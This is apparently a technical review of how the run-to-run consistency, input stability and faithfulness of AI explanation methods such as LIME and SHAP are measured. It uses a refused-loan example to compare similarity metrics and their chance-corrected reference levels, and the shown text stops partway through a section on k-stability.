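# Measuring the Consistency and Dependability of AI Explanations

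## What explanation methods produce and what dependability means

An explanation method is a procedure that takes a trained model, usually with one of its outputs, and returns an account of what produced that output. A bank might use one when its credit model refuses a loan and the applicant wants to know why. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an applicant, Alice, whom a credit-risk model turns down with high confidence. The first run of the explanation procedure ranks the credit amount, her existing credit lines and the duration of the loan as the top three factors. A second run, on the same model, application and refusal, ranks her savings, checking account and credit history highest instead.

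Alice should ask for a smaller, shorter loan if she goes by the first list, but save for a while and reapply if she goes by the second. Lenders, hospitals and public agencies treat explanations like these as authoritative, so it matters whether an explanation would stay the same on a second run, for a slightly different application or with a newer version of the model, and whether it accurately described the model to begin with. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI), the field that builds these explanation methods, have developed ways to measure each of these properties.

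### The main kinds of explanation

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, rests on the idea that a model too tangled to describe as a whole may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it with a medical example. A model predicts that a patient has the flu, and LIME returns a short list of symptoms with weights: sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, the absence of fatigue counts against it. To get there, LIME makes many altered copies of the patient's record, runs the model on each, gives more weight to the copies that resemble the original, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Formally, it looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

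$$L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g),$$

where $L$ measures how badly $g$ imitates the real model $f$ around the input $x$, $\pi_x$ sets how quickly "around" fades out with distance, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. An explanation of this form, with one number per input feature for its contribution to the output, is an attribution.

Shapley values are attributions with an older pedigree. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players, and the players here are features. Suppose a model puts the risk of default at 20% for an applicant about whom it has no information. Low savings alone would raise the figure to 30%, a short credit history alone to 40%, and the two together to 80%. If savings come first, they account for 10 points and the credit history for the remaining 50. If the credit history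 comes first, it accounts for 20 points and savings for 40. The Shapley value is the average over the possible orders: 25 points for savings, 35 for credit history, which add up to the 60 points that needed explaining. For $d$ features the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $S$ runs over every set of features that leaves out feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present.

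Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so someone has to choose what to put in its place. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is based on Shapley values and averages the model's output over plausible values for the absent features. In practice, those values usually come from background data, a sample of other records such as past applicants. With $d$ features, the exact Shapley value of each one is a sum over $2^{d-1}$ sets of the others, or 32,768 sets for a loan form with 16 entries, so the versions of SHAP that work on any model estimate it by sampling.

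For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value simplifies to its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the background average. Suppose a credit score gains 2 points for every 1,000 euros of income, and an applicant earns 30,000 euros. Income contributes −20 points if the average income in the background data is 40,000 euros, but −10 if the average is 35,000. Both values are calculated correctly, and they differ because of the background data, not randomness.

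Gradient methods need access to the inside of the model because they use the slope of the output with respect to each input. The slope at a single point can mislead. If a score rises with income up to 50,000 euros and is flat from there on, the slope for someone on 60,000 is zero, and income appears not to matter. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) describes integrated gradients as adding up the slopes along a path from a baseline input to the actual one. With a baseline of zero income, this method attributes the entire rise to income, but with a baseline of 55,000 it attributes nothing to income, so here too the user's choice affects the explanation. Grad-CAM is a related method for images. It weights the internal maps of an image network by how strongly the score for a class responds to them, and produces a heat map. For a picture classified as a dog, the heat map might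 show a bright patch over the animal's head.

Counterfactual explanations describe a small change to the input that would have produced a different output, rather than assigning scores. For example, a bank would have granted a loan if the applicant's income had been 5,000 euros higher. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, discuss how a person might use such an explanation to understand a decision, contest it, or change the next one. The same refusal usually has many counterfactuals. The bank might also have granted a loan that was 2,000 euros smaller, and which change counts as smallest depends on how one measures distance across features as different as income and loan size. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, note that this choice of distance significantly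 affects the results.

### Four things that can vary

Alice's two lists came from separate runs of the same method on the same model and application. Run-to-run consistency is how similar explanations are under these conditions. Ideally, they would be identical. Nothing about the bank's decision changed between the runs, so any difference comes from the method.

Input stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. *A Novel Metric for Evaluating the Stability of XAI Explanations* (Gawantka, Just and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of software that screens job applicants, where 16 years of experience instead of 14 should not produce a substantially different explanation. But if those two years push an applicant over some threshold in the model, the explanation ought to change, because otherwise it would leave out a real change in how the model treats the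 applicant.

The bank may also retrain its model, on newer records or merely with a different seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Retraining consistency is how alike the explanations of one input are across such versions. Two models can be equally accurate and reach the same verdict on Alice for different reasons, a situation statisticians call the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. A changed explanation may then be a correct report about a changed model. (Alice may still feel, with some justice, that she has been given the runaround.)

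Finally, the bank could change the explanation method. Agreement between methods is how similar their explanations are for the same model and input. Schuster and Boge (2025) argue in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that the comparison only makes sense if the methods are meant to measure the same thing. Methods that look comparable can fail this condition. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020), a study of credit scoring, describes a version of LIME whose coefficients are slopes. In the linear income example above, it would give income a positive number because more income means a higher score. SHAP gives a negative number because this applicant earns less than average, but both numbers describe the model correctly.

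All four properties compare explanations with each other, whereas faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model actually does. One can therefore measure all four without learning anything about faithfulness.

### Reliability and validity

Psychologists and political scientists, who have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly, describe this split as one between reliability and validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, follows them in treating reliability as the stability of scores across repeated measurements. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) uses construct validity to mean whether an instrument captures the phenomenon it claims to measure. Run-to-run consistency is reliability in the plainest sense, and faithfulness is validity. An explanation method is dependable when its results are both repeatable under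 stated conditions and faithful to the model.

Reliability alone is easy to achieve. If the bank fixes the random seed of its explanation software, Alice will get the same three reasons every time she asks, but they will be as arbitrary as before. Dembinsky and colleagues give a more extreme example, a method that names the same concept whatever the input. It would score perfectly on repeatability, stability under small changes and brevity, but would almost certainly be wrong.

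Agreement between methods is hard to place in this scheme. Measurement theory treats it as evidence of validity, called convergent validity. If several instruments for the same property give matching readings, they may all be detecting it. But *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that indicators may also agree because they share a bias, so their agreement supports validity only alongside an account of why they measure the intended property. Schuster and Boge, working from the philosophy of science, similarly want each method to pass on its own before anyone compares it with others. They also require explanations to differ when the models or cases clearly differ. If methods agree even where their explanations should differ in this way, they are agreeing for the wrong reasons.

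### Why there is usually no correct explanation to check against

Anyone can eventually check a credit model's prediction, because the borrower pays or defaults. Nothing comparable ever arrives for the explanation.

Part of the reason is that the only complete account of a large neural network is the network itself, and an explanation is meant to be shorter. Schuster and Boge describe this as a trade-off between abstraction and faithfulness. What an explanation can safely leave out depends on who needs it. An engineer looking for a bug wants more detail than a customer deciding whether to trust a result.

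But model size can't fully explain the difficulty, because it also arises in very small models. In the linear income example, every weight is known, yet income contributes −20 or −10 points depending on the background data. Hwang and colleagues treat the background as part of the definition of what SHAP estimates, so changing the background changes the quantity being estimated. Income's contribution is therefore defined only relative to a chosen background.

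Human judgement can't establish whether an explanation is faithful either. Suppose the heat map for the dog picture lights up the grass. The method may have failed, or it may have correctly shown that the model recognises dogs by the grass around them. A viewer cannot tell which, as Dembinsky and colleagues point out. The opposite case is worse, since a sensible-looking map can lead viewers to trust a model that may not deserve it. Agreement with human expectations is called plausibility, and it is a separate property from faithfulness. Researchers still rely on it often. The most popular group of metrics in the review, with 119 references, compares explanations with annotated or synthetic answers, and when people supply the annotations, the comparison tends to measure plausibility.

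Schuster and Boge conclude that, without a correct answer to check against, consistency is in general the only means of making explanations more trustworthy. This seems too strong. Researchers can build test cases in which the right answer is known by construction, and they can alter the features an explanation names and see how the model responds. These tests of faithfulness have serious problems, but they do compare the explanation with the model's behavior. Schuster and Boge are more convincing when they argue that an explanation that varies unpredictably across similar cases cannot be reliable, while consistency alone doesn't guarantee correctness.

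### The same words for different things

Research papers differ in how they use "stability" and "consistency". Visani and colleagues use "stability" to mean that repeated calls to LIME give the same result. A 2019 survey by Carvalho and colleagues, quoted by Gawantka and colleagues, uses it to mean that similar inputs get similar explanations, and reserves "consistency" for comparisons between different models. Seth and Sankarapu group stability and consistency under "robustness", along with resistance to deliberate attack.

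Lundberg and Lee use "consistency" in another sense, which probably causes the most confusion. Theirs is a mathematical condition requiring that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same, whatever the other features are, the feature's attribution must not fall. Exact Shapley values satisfy this condition, so SHAP values are consistent in this sense, but that is compatible with what happened to Alice.

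| Property | What changes | What stays the same | Names in other works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run consistency | The run | Model, input, method | "Stability" (Visani and colleagues); "reliability" (Gawantka and colleagues); "consistency" (Dembinsky and colleagues) |
| Input stability | The input, slightly | Model, method | "Stability" (Gawantka and colleagues); part of "continuity" (Dembinsky and colleagues) |
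| Retraining consistency | The trained model | Input, method | "Consistency" (Carvalho and colleagues) |
| Agreement between methods | The method | Model, input | "Explanatory robustness" (Schuster and Boge) |

The VXAI review is the most thorough attempt to organize the metrics for evaluating explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 1,459 papers, kept the 362 that proposed a metric or a variant of one, and merged the more than 400 metrics into 41 groups. They sorted the groups under seven headings according to what a good explanation should achieve, and two of these headings concern variation. "Continuity" means that similar cases receive similar explanations. A case is an input together with a model, so continuity covers small changes to either, as well as deliberate manipulation. "Consistency" means that repeated evaluation of the same case gives a stable explanation.

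Only two of the 41 groups clearly belong under consistency. One compares repeated runs, and the other compares runs with different settings of the method. Faithfulness, which the review calls "fidelity", has 18. Dembinsky and colleagues think the imbalance probably reflects how easy repeatability is to quantify. That is a fair point, though it is harder to say how much variation is too much. Coverage is also uneven across types of explanation. Researchers have applied 25 of the groups to attributions and only two to natural-language explanations.

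The other two sources of variation have no heading of their own. Comparisons between methods appear mainly under plausibility, with partial credit for fidelity. Agreement across separately trained models is deliberately excluded from the definition of consistency, on the grounds that different models need not reason alike. This is right for judging explanation methods, since a method shouldn't lose marks for reporting a real difference. But someone in Alice's position still needs to know about retraining consistency. If she follows the advice in her first explanation and applies again six months later, a new model may judge her, and the old advice may no longer hold, even if the explanation method is not at fault.

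## How the difference between two explanations is measured

Measuring run-to-run consistency, input stability, retraining consistency or agreement between methods requires measuring how much two explanations differ. There are many ways to do this. In *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018) counted at least 15 measures for a closely related problem, comparing the sets of features that an algorithm picks for training a model. They also repeated a warning that researchers may come to favour whichever measure makes their own method look stable.

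Suppose an explanation method runs twice on the same refused loan and returns these attributions:

| Feature | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Credit history | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Loan duration | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Existing credits | 0.04 | 0.05 |

No attribution changed by more than 0.02, but the main reason for the refusal switched from savings to credit history. The two explanations are nearly identical by some measures and quite different by others.

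### Comparing the numbers

Write $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the attributions that the two runs give to feature $i$, out of $d$ features. Euclidean distance is

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2},$$

which comes to $\sqrt{0.0010} \approx 0.032$ here. Cosine similarity measures the angle between the two lists of numbers:

$$\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}} = \frac{0.172}{0.1725} \approx 0.997,$$

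where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction.

Euclidean distance depends on the units of the model's output. If the bank's model returned percentages instead of probabilities, the same two explanations would be 3.2 apart. Cosine similarity doesn't have this problem because it ignores overall size. It would be 1 if every attribution in run B were double the one in run A. Small attributions also have little effect on it. If run B had the same two largest attributions as run A and zero for the other two, the cosine would be 0.99. Neither measure compares the order of the features.

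### Comparing the order

Researchers usually rank features by absolute attribution, so that a strong reason against a loan ranks as high as a strong reason for it. The sign drops out at this step. If $R_i$ and $R'_i$ are the ranks of feature $i$ in the two runs, and there are no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (R_i - R'_i)^2}{d(d^2-1)}.$$

Every feature in the example moved by one place, so $\rho = 1 - 24/60 = 0.6$. Kendall's version looks at pairs of features. With $C$ pairs in the same order in both runs and $D$ pairs in opposite orders,

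$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{d(d-1)/2}.$$

The two runs order four of the six pairs alike and two differently, which gives $\tau = 2/6 \approx 0.33$. Both measures run from −1, for a reversed ranking, to 1, for an identical one. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses Kendall's $\tau$ for individual explanations because it is more sensitive to local swaps. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) instead reports the share of pairs in the same order. That share is 0.67 in the example, which looks like closer agreement than a $\tau$ of 0.33 but carries the same information.

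Rank correlations ignore both the size of the gaps between features and where in the list a change happens. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) illustrates the second point with a list of 26 features labeled a to z. Swapping a and b at the top lowers either correlation exactly as much as swapping y and z at the bottom. The drop is tiny in both cases, and Kendall's $\tau$ is still 0.994 after the top feature has changed.

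### Comparing the top of the list

Top-k Jaccard distance looks only at which features made the top $k$. If $A_k$ and $B_k$ are the two sets,

$$1 - \frac{|A_k \cap B_k|}{|A_k \cup B_k|}.$$

Loan duration is third in run A and existing credits is third in run B, so the two top-three sets share two of the four features that appear in either, and the distance is 0.5. At $k=2$ the distance would be 0, and at $k=1$ it would be 1. The measure ignores the order of features within the top $k$ and all features outside it.

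Rank-biased overlap (RBO) takes account of order as well. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, designed it for lists such as search results, which may share only some items and where the top matters most. It checks the overlap at every depth, then averages the results with weights that shrink further down. For complete rankings, Hwang and colleagues use

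$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d} p^{\ell-1} O_\ell + p^d,$$

where $O_\ell$ is the fraction of the top $\ell$ features that the two lists share. In the example these fractions are 0, 1, 2/3 and 1. The parameter $p$ sets how slowly the weights fall. Hwang and colleagues choose $p = 1 - 1/d$, or 0.75 for four features, which gives 0.70. With $p = 0.5$ the answer would be 0.46, and with $p = 0.9$ it would be 0.87, so an RBO score means little without its $p$. RBO ignores signs and the size of gaps.

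Sign agreement, from Krishna and colleagues, is the fraction of the top $k$ features that appear in both lists and push the output in the same direction:

$$\frac{|\{i \in A_k \cap B_k : \operatorname{sign}(a_i) = \operatorname{sign}(b_i)\}|}{k}.$$

Sign agreement is 2/3 at $k=3$ in the example, even though every sign is the same, because one feature dropped out of the top three. A low score can therefore come from changed signs or from a changed set of top features, and readers need the plain overlap as well to tell which. Sign agreement ignores the order of the features and the size of their attributions.

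The choice among these measures can decide what a study concludes. In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) compared the LIME explanations for a patient's description of symptoms before and after changing "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked". Nine measures gave similarities from 0.10 to 0.90. When they searched for word changes that would lower similarity to 50%, they succeeded on 98% of symptom descriptions using the Jaccard measure but on 8% using RBO with $p = 0.9$. The 0.10 came from what they call Kendall's tau distance, but their formula counts the positions at which two lists have different words, and by that count runs A and B have nothing in common.

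### Comparing heatmaps

For images, the usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is Jaccard similarity applied to pixels. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, rescale each heatmap to run from 0 to 1, mark the set $M$ of pixels above 0.2, and compute

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap M'|}{|M \cup M'|}.$$

If each map marks 100 pixels and 60 of them coincide, the IoU is 60/140, or 0.43. The measure doesn't account for how bright the marked pixels are or how far apart they are. Two patches that don't overlap score 0 whether they are side by side or in opposite corners.

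Elangovan and Ting therefore add the shift in the map's centre of mass, the correlation between pixel values, and the change in how concentrated the map is. They compared LayerCAM heatmaps from three chest X-ray networks before and after further training. InceptionV3 was the most stable by IoU (0.777) and ResNet50V2 the least (0.519). The order of the three networks was reversed by correlation, although correlation varied widely from image to image. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* uses structural similarity, which needs no threshold and compares brightness, contrast and structure patch by patch.

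### Near-ties

Runs A and B have similar attributions but different rankings because the attributions fall into two pairs of nearly equal values. Savings leads credit history by only 0.02 in run A, so a shift of 0.02 in each is enough to reverse their order. Run C is the same as run A except that savings rises from 0.30 to 0.45.

| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 0.032 | 0.150 |
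| Cosine similarity | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.6 | 1 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.33 | 1 |
| Top-3 Jaccard distance | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rank-biased overlap (p = 0.75) | 0.70 | 1 |
| Sign agreement (top 3) | 0.67 | 1 |

Run C is nearly five times as far from A as B is, but its ranking is identical to A's. B is the better match by Euclidean distance and cosine similarity, while C is better by every other measure in the table.

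Near-ties for the most important feature are common in practice. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) describes running two Shapley estimators 50 times on 30 inputs from each of several datasets. On more than a quarter of the inputs, a test at the 5% level could not confirm which feature ranked first.

One response is to treat features as tied when their scores are too close to rank reliably. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, explain that statisticians traditionally read a tie as uncertainty about which item comes first. If the noise in the loan example is around 0.02, an analyst could treat savings and credit history as tied, and the other two features as tied with each other. Two variants of Kendall's $\tau$ are common when there are ties. One averages over all the orders that the ties allow and gives 0.67. The other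 corrects for the information lost to ties and gives 1, so the two explanations no longer disagree. Treating close scores as ties is a reasonable way to judge the method, but it doesn't help an applicant whose letter names savings as the main reason.

Exact ties also distort comparisons of rankings. Hwang and colleagues explain predictions on a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, where each explanation has only ten nonzero attributions. The other 268 are tied at zero, so their order depends only on the sorting routine. Corsi and Urbano found that breaking ties by a fixed label, such as a document's ID, inflates similarity because the tied items land in the same order in both lists.

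### Why a raw score needs a reference level

A top-3 Jaccard distance of 0.5 is the worst possible result with four features, since any two sets of three share at least two features. On a loan form with 16 entries, two top threes picked at random have an average distance of 0.88, so 0.5 is much better than chance. RBO has a similar problem, since even a completely reversed ranking of four features scores 0.52 when $p = 0.75$.

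Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, corrects for this by subtracting the overlap expected from chance. Two random sets of $k$ features out of $n$ share $k^2/n$ on average, so if the observed overlap is $r$, the index is

$$\frac{r - k^2/n}{k - k^2/n}.$$

Kuncheva's index, which corrects for the overlap expected by chance, is 1 for identical feature sets and about 0 for random ones. Two sets of three features that share two score −0.33 if there are four features in total, and 0.59 if there are 16. Nogueira and colleagues show that, without such a correction, Jaccard similarity between random sets rises with the size of the sets, so a top-10 score is not comparable with a top-3 score. They generalise Kuncheva's index to sets of different sizes and provide confidence intervals for it.

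Chance is a weak standard, however, because a method could pick features far better than random selection and still give applicants different advice every week. Hwang and colleagues use stricter reference levels, based on how far apart two explanations would be if both were noisy versions of the same one.

For magnitudes they use a Dirichlet distribution, which splits a fixed total at random among the features. The total, $T$, is 0.4. On average a leading group of $r$ features, a third of them rounded down, receives a share $\rho$ (not Spearman's), divided equally, and the remaining features divide the rest equally. The average share $s_i$ of feature $i$ is therefore $\rho/r$ inside the leading group and $(1-\rho)/(d-r)$ outside it. A parameter $\kappa$ sets how closely each draw keeps to these averages. For two independent draws $X$ and $Y$,

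$$\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|^2 = 2T^2 \cdot \frac{1 - \sum_i s_i^2}{\kappa+1},$$

and the square root of this is the reference level for Euclidean distance. With four features, $\rho = 0.7$ and $\kappa = 10$, it is 0.118. Hwang and colleagues vary $\rho$ from 0.6 to 0.8 and $\kappa$ from 5 to 15, which gives a band from 0.083 to 0.177. Runs A and B, at 0.032, are well below it.

For rankings they use a Mallows model. It starts from a central order and makes other orders less likely the more pairs they reverse:

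$$P(\pi) \propto q^{\,\text{number of reversed pairs}}.$$

At $q = 0$ the model always returns the central order, and as $q$ approaches 1 all orders become equally likely. For $q$ of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, Hwang and colleagues draw two rankings around the same centre, measure the distance between them, and average over 20,000 simulated draws. With four features, the average can be calculated exactly, and it ranges from 0.23 to 0.31 for top-3 Jaccard distance and from 0.18 to 0.26 for $1 - \mathrm{RBO}$. The distances between runs A and B are above both ranges, at 0.5 and 0.30. The real explanations that Hwang and colleagues studied often showed the same pattern, with Euclidean distances below the reference and ranking distances above it.

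They also build a reference for all five runs together by computing how often five simulated rankings disagree, on average, at least as much as the five real ones. For Alice's refusal, this happens 0.2% of the time.

### Does the reference level depend on the parameters?

The reference depends on the choice of $T$, $\rho$, $\kappa$ and $q$. Hwang and colleagues chose central values that roughly match what they saw in real SHAP output, which makes the reference somewhat circular. A difference above the reference is larger than is typical for such explanations, but the typical difference might already be too large. They call the models yardsticks, and say that the bands are neither confidence intervals nor tests with a known rate of false alarms.

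The choice matters more for some measures than for others. Top-3 Jaccard distance jumps from 0 to 0.5 when one feature changes, and in the settings tested, the threshold (the bottom of the band) is below 0.5. Any change in the top three therefore counts as exceeding the reference. The result is just the percentage of comparisons in which the set changed, which is useful to know but needs no random model. In the four-feature example, no value of $q$ would change the verdict, because even fully random orders average only 0.375. The RBO verdict is less robust, because the observed 0.30 is above the Mallows band but just below the 0.32 that fully random orders would give.

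The Dirichlet level is harder to justify. It is proportional to $T$, which is the same for every applicant. With four features, two explanations whose absolute attributions each add up to only 0.05 could give weight to entirely different features and still be at most 0.071 apart, below the bottom of the band. The model is also lenient because, with 16 features, the five leading ones have equal expected shares. Two draws therefore put those five in unrelated orders, whereas two Mallows draws share a central order. Some of the contrast between stable Euclidean distances and unstable rankings may therefore come from the reference levels used to judge them.

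Kuncheva's correction has no parameters to tune, but it assumes that every set of features is equally likely. Han and Kim (2026) show how much such an assumption can matter in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, which examines whether attributions on DNA sequences land on a known pattern. For a 19-letter pattern in a 512-letter window, the overlap expected by chance is 0.0385 if the pattern could be anywhere, but 0.0697 given that these patterns tend to sit near the middle. In *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, Han and Kim (2026) measured the chance level for heatmaps of heart ultrasound videos by scoring random maps in the same way as real ones. It was 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, so the same raw overlap means different things in the two groups.

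A method's own noise can also serve as the yardstick, in place of a random model. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tests how explanations change when a model receives a number such as age as a band instead of an exact value. LIME's rankings before and after had a correlation of at least 0.986, while two repeats of LIME with nothing changed reached only 0.944. Banding therefore had a smaller effect than LIME's ordinary noise. The higher correlation doesn't mean banding made LIME more stable, because the before-and-after comparisons shared a random seed and the repeats did not. This approach works for judging changes to the input, the model or the data, but it can't show whether the noise itself is acceptable.

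No reference level is neutral, but omitting one is worse, because readers will then supply their own, probably by treating 0.5 as halfway. A study can state its random model, vary its parameters, and report whether the conclusion changes.

### Choosing a measure

The best guide to choosing a measure is what the reader will do with the explanation. When Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 said they relied on the set of top features, usually the top five to ten. Nineteen looked at signs, 18 at the order of the top features, and 16 at the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score. A loan applicant probably reads less of an explanation than these specialists do.

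If the applicant will see only the main reason, the relevant measure is how often the leading feature changes. A switch between two nearly tied features should count as a full change, since the applicant won't learn from the letter that they were close. A high rank correlation over the whole list doesn't show that the leading feature is stable, as the 26-feature example illustrates.

Top-3 Jaccard distance works well for a letter that gives three reasons in no particular order. If the letter ranks the reasons, RBO with a low $p$ is better because it also reflects changes in their order.

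An auditor who wants to know whether age counted for or against applicants needs the sign of age's attribution in every run, even when age is not among the top $k$ features. The auditor also needs the size of each attribution, because a sign that flips between +0.001 and −0.001 shows only that the attribution is close to zero.

The full vector matters when someone calculates with it, for example by adding up the contributions of all the features related to income. Euclidean distance, which is in the units of the model's output, is then appropriate, or cosine similarity if only the proportions matter. Both measures make sense for comparing repeated runs of one method, but usually not for comparing different methods. Of the 25 data scientists, 24 said that the raw values from different methods were not directly comparable.

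## Repeated runs of one method on one prediction

Alice's two lists of reasons came from the same method, model and application. Only the random numbers the software drew were different. LIME draws random numbers at one step, while Kernel SHAP, a widely used version of SHAP that works on any model, can draw them at two. A remedy for one of those two steps doesn't help with the other.

### Where chance enters LIME

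According to Visani and colleagues, LIME starts on tabular data by fitting a normal distribution to each feature and drawing artificial records from these distributions, as if the features were independent. It runs the model on these records and weights them by their closeness to the applicant's record, using a bell-shaped function called the kernel. It then selects a handful of features, usually with the Lasso. Finally, it calculates a coefficient for each remaining feature with a weighted ridge regression, a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients slightly.

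LIME's only random step is drawing the artificial records, but two later steps, weighting the records and selecting features, can magnify the effect of that randomness. LIME draws records from across the whole range of the data, so a narrow kernel gives most of them almost no weight, and 1,000 records may be only as informative as a much smaller sample. The Lasso then adds features one at a time, each time picking the one most strongly correlated with the part of the model's output that is still unexplained. If two features are nearly tied, a slightly different batch of records can change which one it picks, which can also change the features it adds later.

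Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, ran LIME 100 times on one tumour from a breast cancer dataset, with 1,000 artificial records and five features per explanation. Only three features appeared in every explanation. In a set of 20 runs, pairs of runs had the same top feature 61% of the time, although the top two features were always the same two. The fourth and fifth features also varied between runs.

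For images, LIME's features are regions of the picture. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures run-to-run consistency as the average Spearman correlation over all pairs of runs. It keeps the division into regions fixed so that every run ranks the same regions.

### Where chance enters Kernel SHAP

Shapley values are also the solution to a regression problem. Suppose one takes every subset of the features, computes the model's output with only those features present, and fits a simple sum with one term per feature. With the right weights on the subsets, the fitted terms are exactly the Shapley values. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, explain how Kernel SHAP shortens the work by drawing $n$ subsets at random and fitting the regression to those. For $d$ features, it draws the subset $S$ with probability proportional to

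$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

This favours very small and very large subsets. With 16 features, about a third of the draws contain either a single feature or all but one.

The background data are the other source of randomness. If the software fills in absent features from 100 past applicants picked at random, a second run with another 100 produces a different average output for every subset.

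When there are few features, a computer can evaluate every subset instead of sampling them. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, while 16 have 65,536. Background sampling adds noise whether or not the subsets are sampled.

### How the error shrinks

Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of samples. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved this for the subset sampling in Kernel SHAP. If $\hat\phi_n$ is the estimate from $n$ subsets and $\phi$ the exact Shapley values, then for large $n$

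$$\sqrt{n}\,(\hat\phi_n - \phi) \approx \mathcal{N}(0, \mathcal{T}),$$

where the matrix $\mathcal{T}$ depends on the model and the input but not on $n$. The standard deviation of feature $j$'s attribution is therefore $\sqrt{\mathcal{T}_{jj}/n}$, and four times as many subsets halve it. Mayer and Wüthrich checked the formula on a four-feature example with 1,000 repetitions at each sample size, and it was already accurate at 256 draws. (Four features have only 14 subsets to draw from, so nobody would sample them in practice, but this made the exact answer available.) If the model's output is a plain sum of separate effects, there is no sampling error at all once the draws suffice to fit the regression.

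LIME follows the same rule. *GLIME* (2023) and *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) both prove that a number of samples proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ is enough to bring LIME's coefficients within $\epsilon$ of the values they would converge to with unlimited samples. The other factors in these bounds are so large that the bounds aren't useful for choosing a sample size. For an image with 20 regions, one factor in the second bound is $20^7$, or 1.28 billion.

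Halving the noise may not be enough to settle a ranking. Suppose savings has a true attribution of 0.30 and credit history 0.28, and that with 1,000 samples each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.02. If the errors are normal and independent, more samples have this effect:

| Samples | Standard deviation | Chance that two runs disagree on which is larger |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 36% |
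| 4,000 | 0.010 | 14% |
| 16,000 | 0.005 | 0.5% |

If the true gap were 0.002 instead of 0.02, each of these levels of agreement would take 100 times as many samples. The number of samples needed for a stable ranking therefore depends mostly on the size of the gap, which the user doesn't know in advance.

### Two stability indices for LIME

Visani and colleagues propose running LIME several times under the same conditions and computing two scores. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) measures how consistently LIME selects the same features. For each pair of runs, it takes the share of the $p$ selected features that appear in both, averages over all pairs and multiplies by 100. If two runs select three features each and have two in common, the VSI is 67. Some overlap occurs by chance, so if LIME picks seven features out of 20, a VSI of 35 is no better than random selection.

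The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) compares the coefficient values across runs. Each run yields a 95% confidence interval for every coefficient, calculated with the standard error formula for weighted ridge regression. For each feature, the CSI takes all pairs of runs that selected it and calculates the share whose intervals overlap. It then averages these shares over features and again multiplies by 100.

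Overlap is a lenient test. If the intervals are accurate, two of them fail to overlap only when the coefficients differ by more than 3.92 standard errors, which happens in about 0.6% of pairs. This is true for any number of samples, because noisier coefficients have wider intervals. A high CSI therefore doesn't show that the coefficients are precise, and a LIME setup with far too few samples could have a CSI of 99. A low CSI does indicate that the coefficients vary more than the regression's error formula predicts.

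Visani and colleagues tested the indices on a model that predicts loan repayment, trained on records pooled from several Italian financial institutions. They ran LIME ten times on one reliable borrower. With a suitable kernel width and ridge penalty, both indices were high, and the main reasons for the prediction were the borrower's credit bureau score and the absence of missed instalments. With badly chosen settings, the explanations differed from run to run and the indices fell. Computing the indices took under 12 seconds on a laptop, so there is little reason to rely on a single run.

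### k-stability

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ask how far down the ranking a reader can trust the order. They run the method many times and treat each feature's attributions as a distribution. For two features with densities $p$ and $q$, they define the distance

$$d(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p,q)}{\int \max(p,q)},$$

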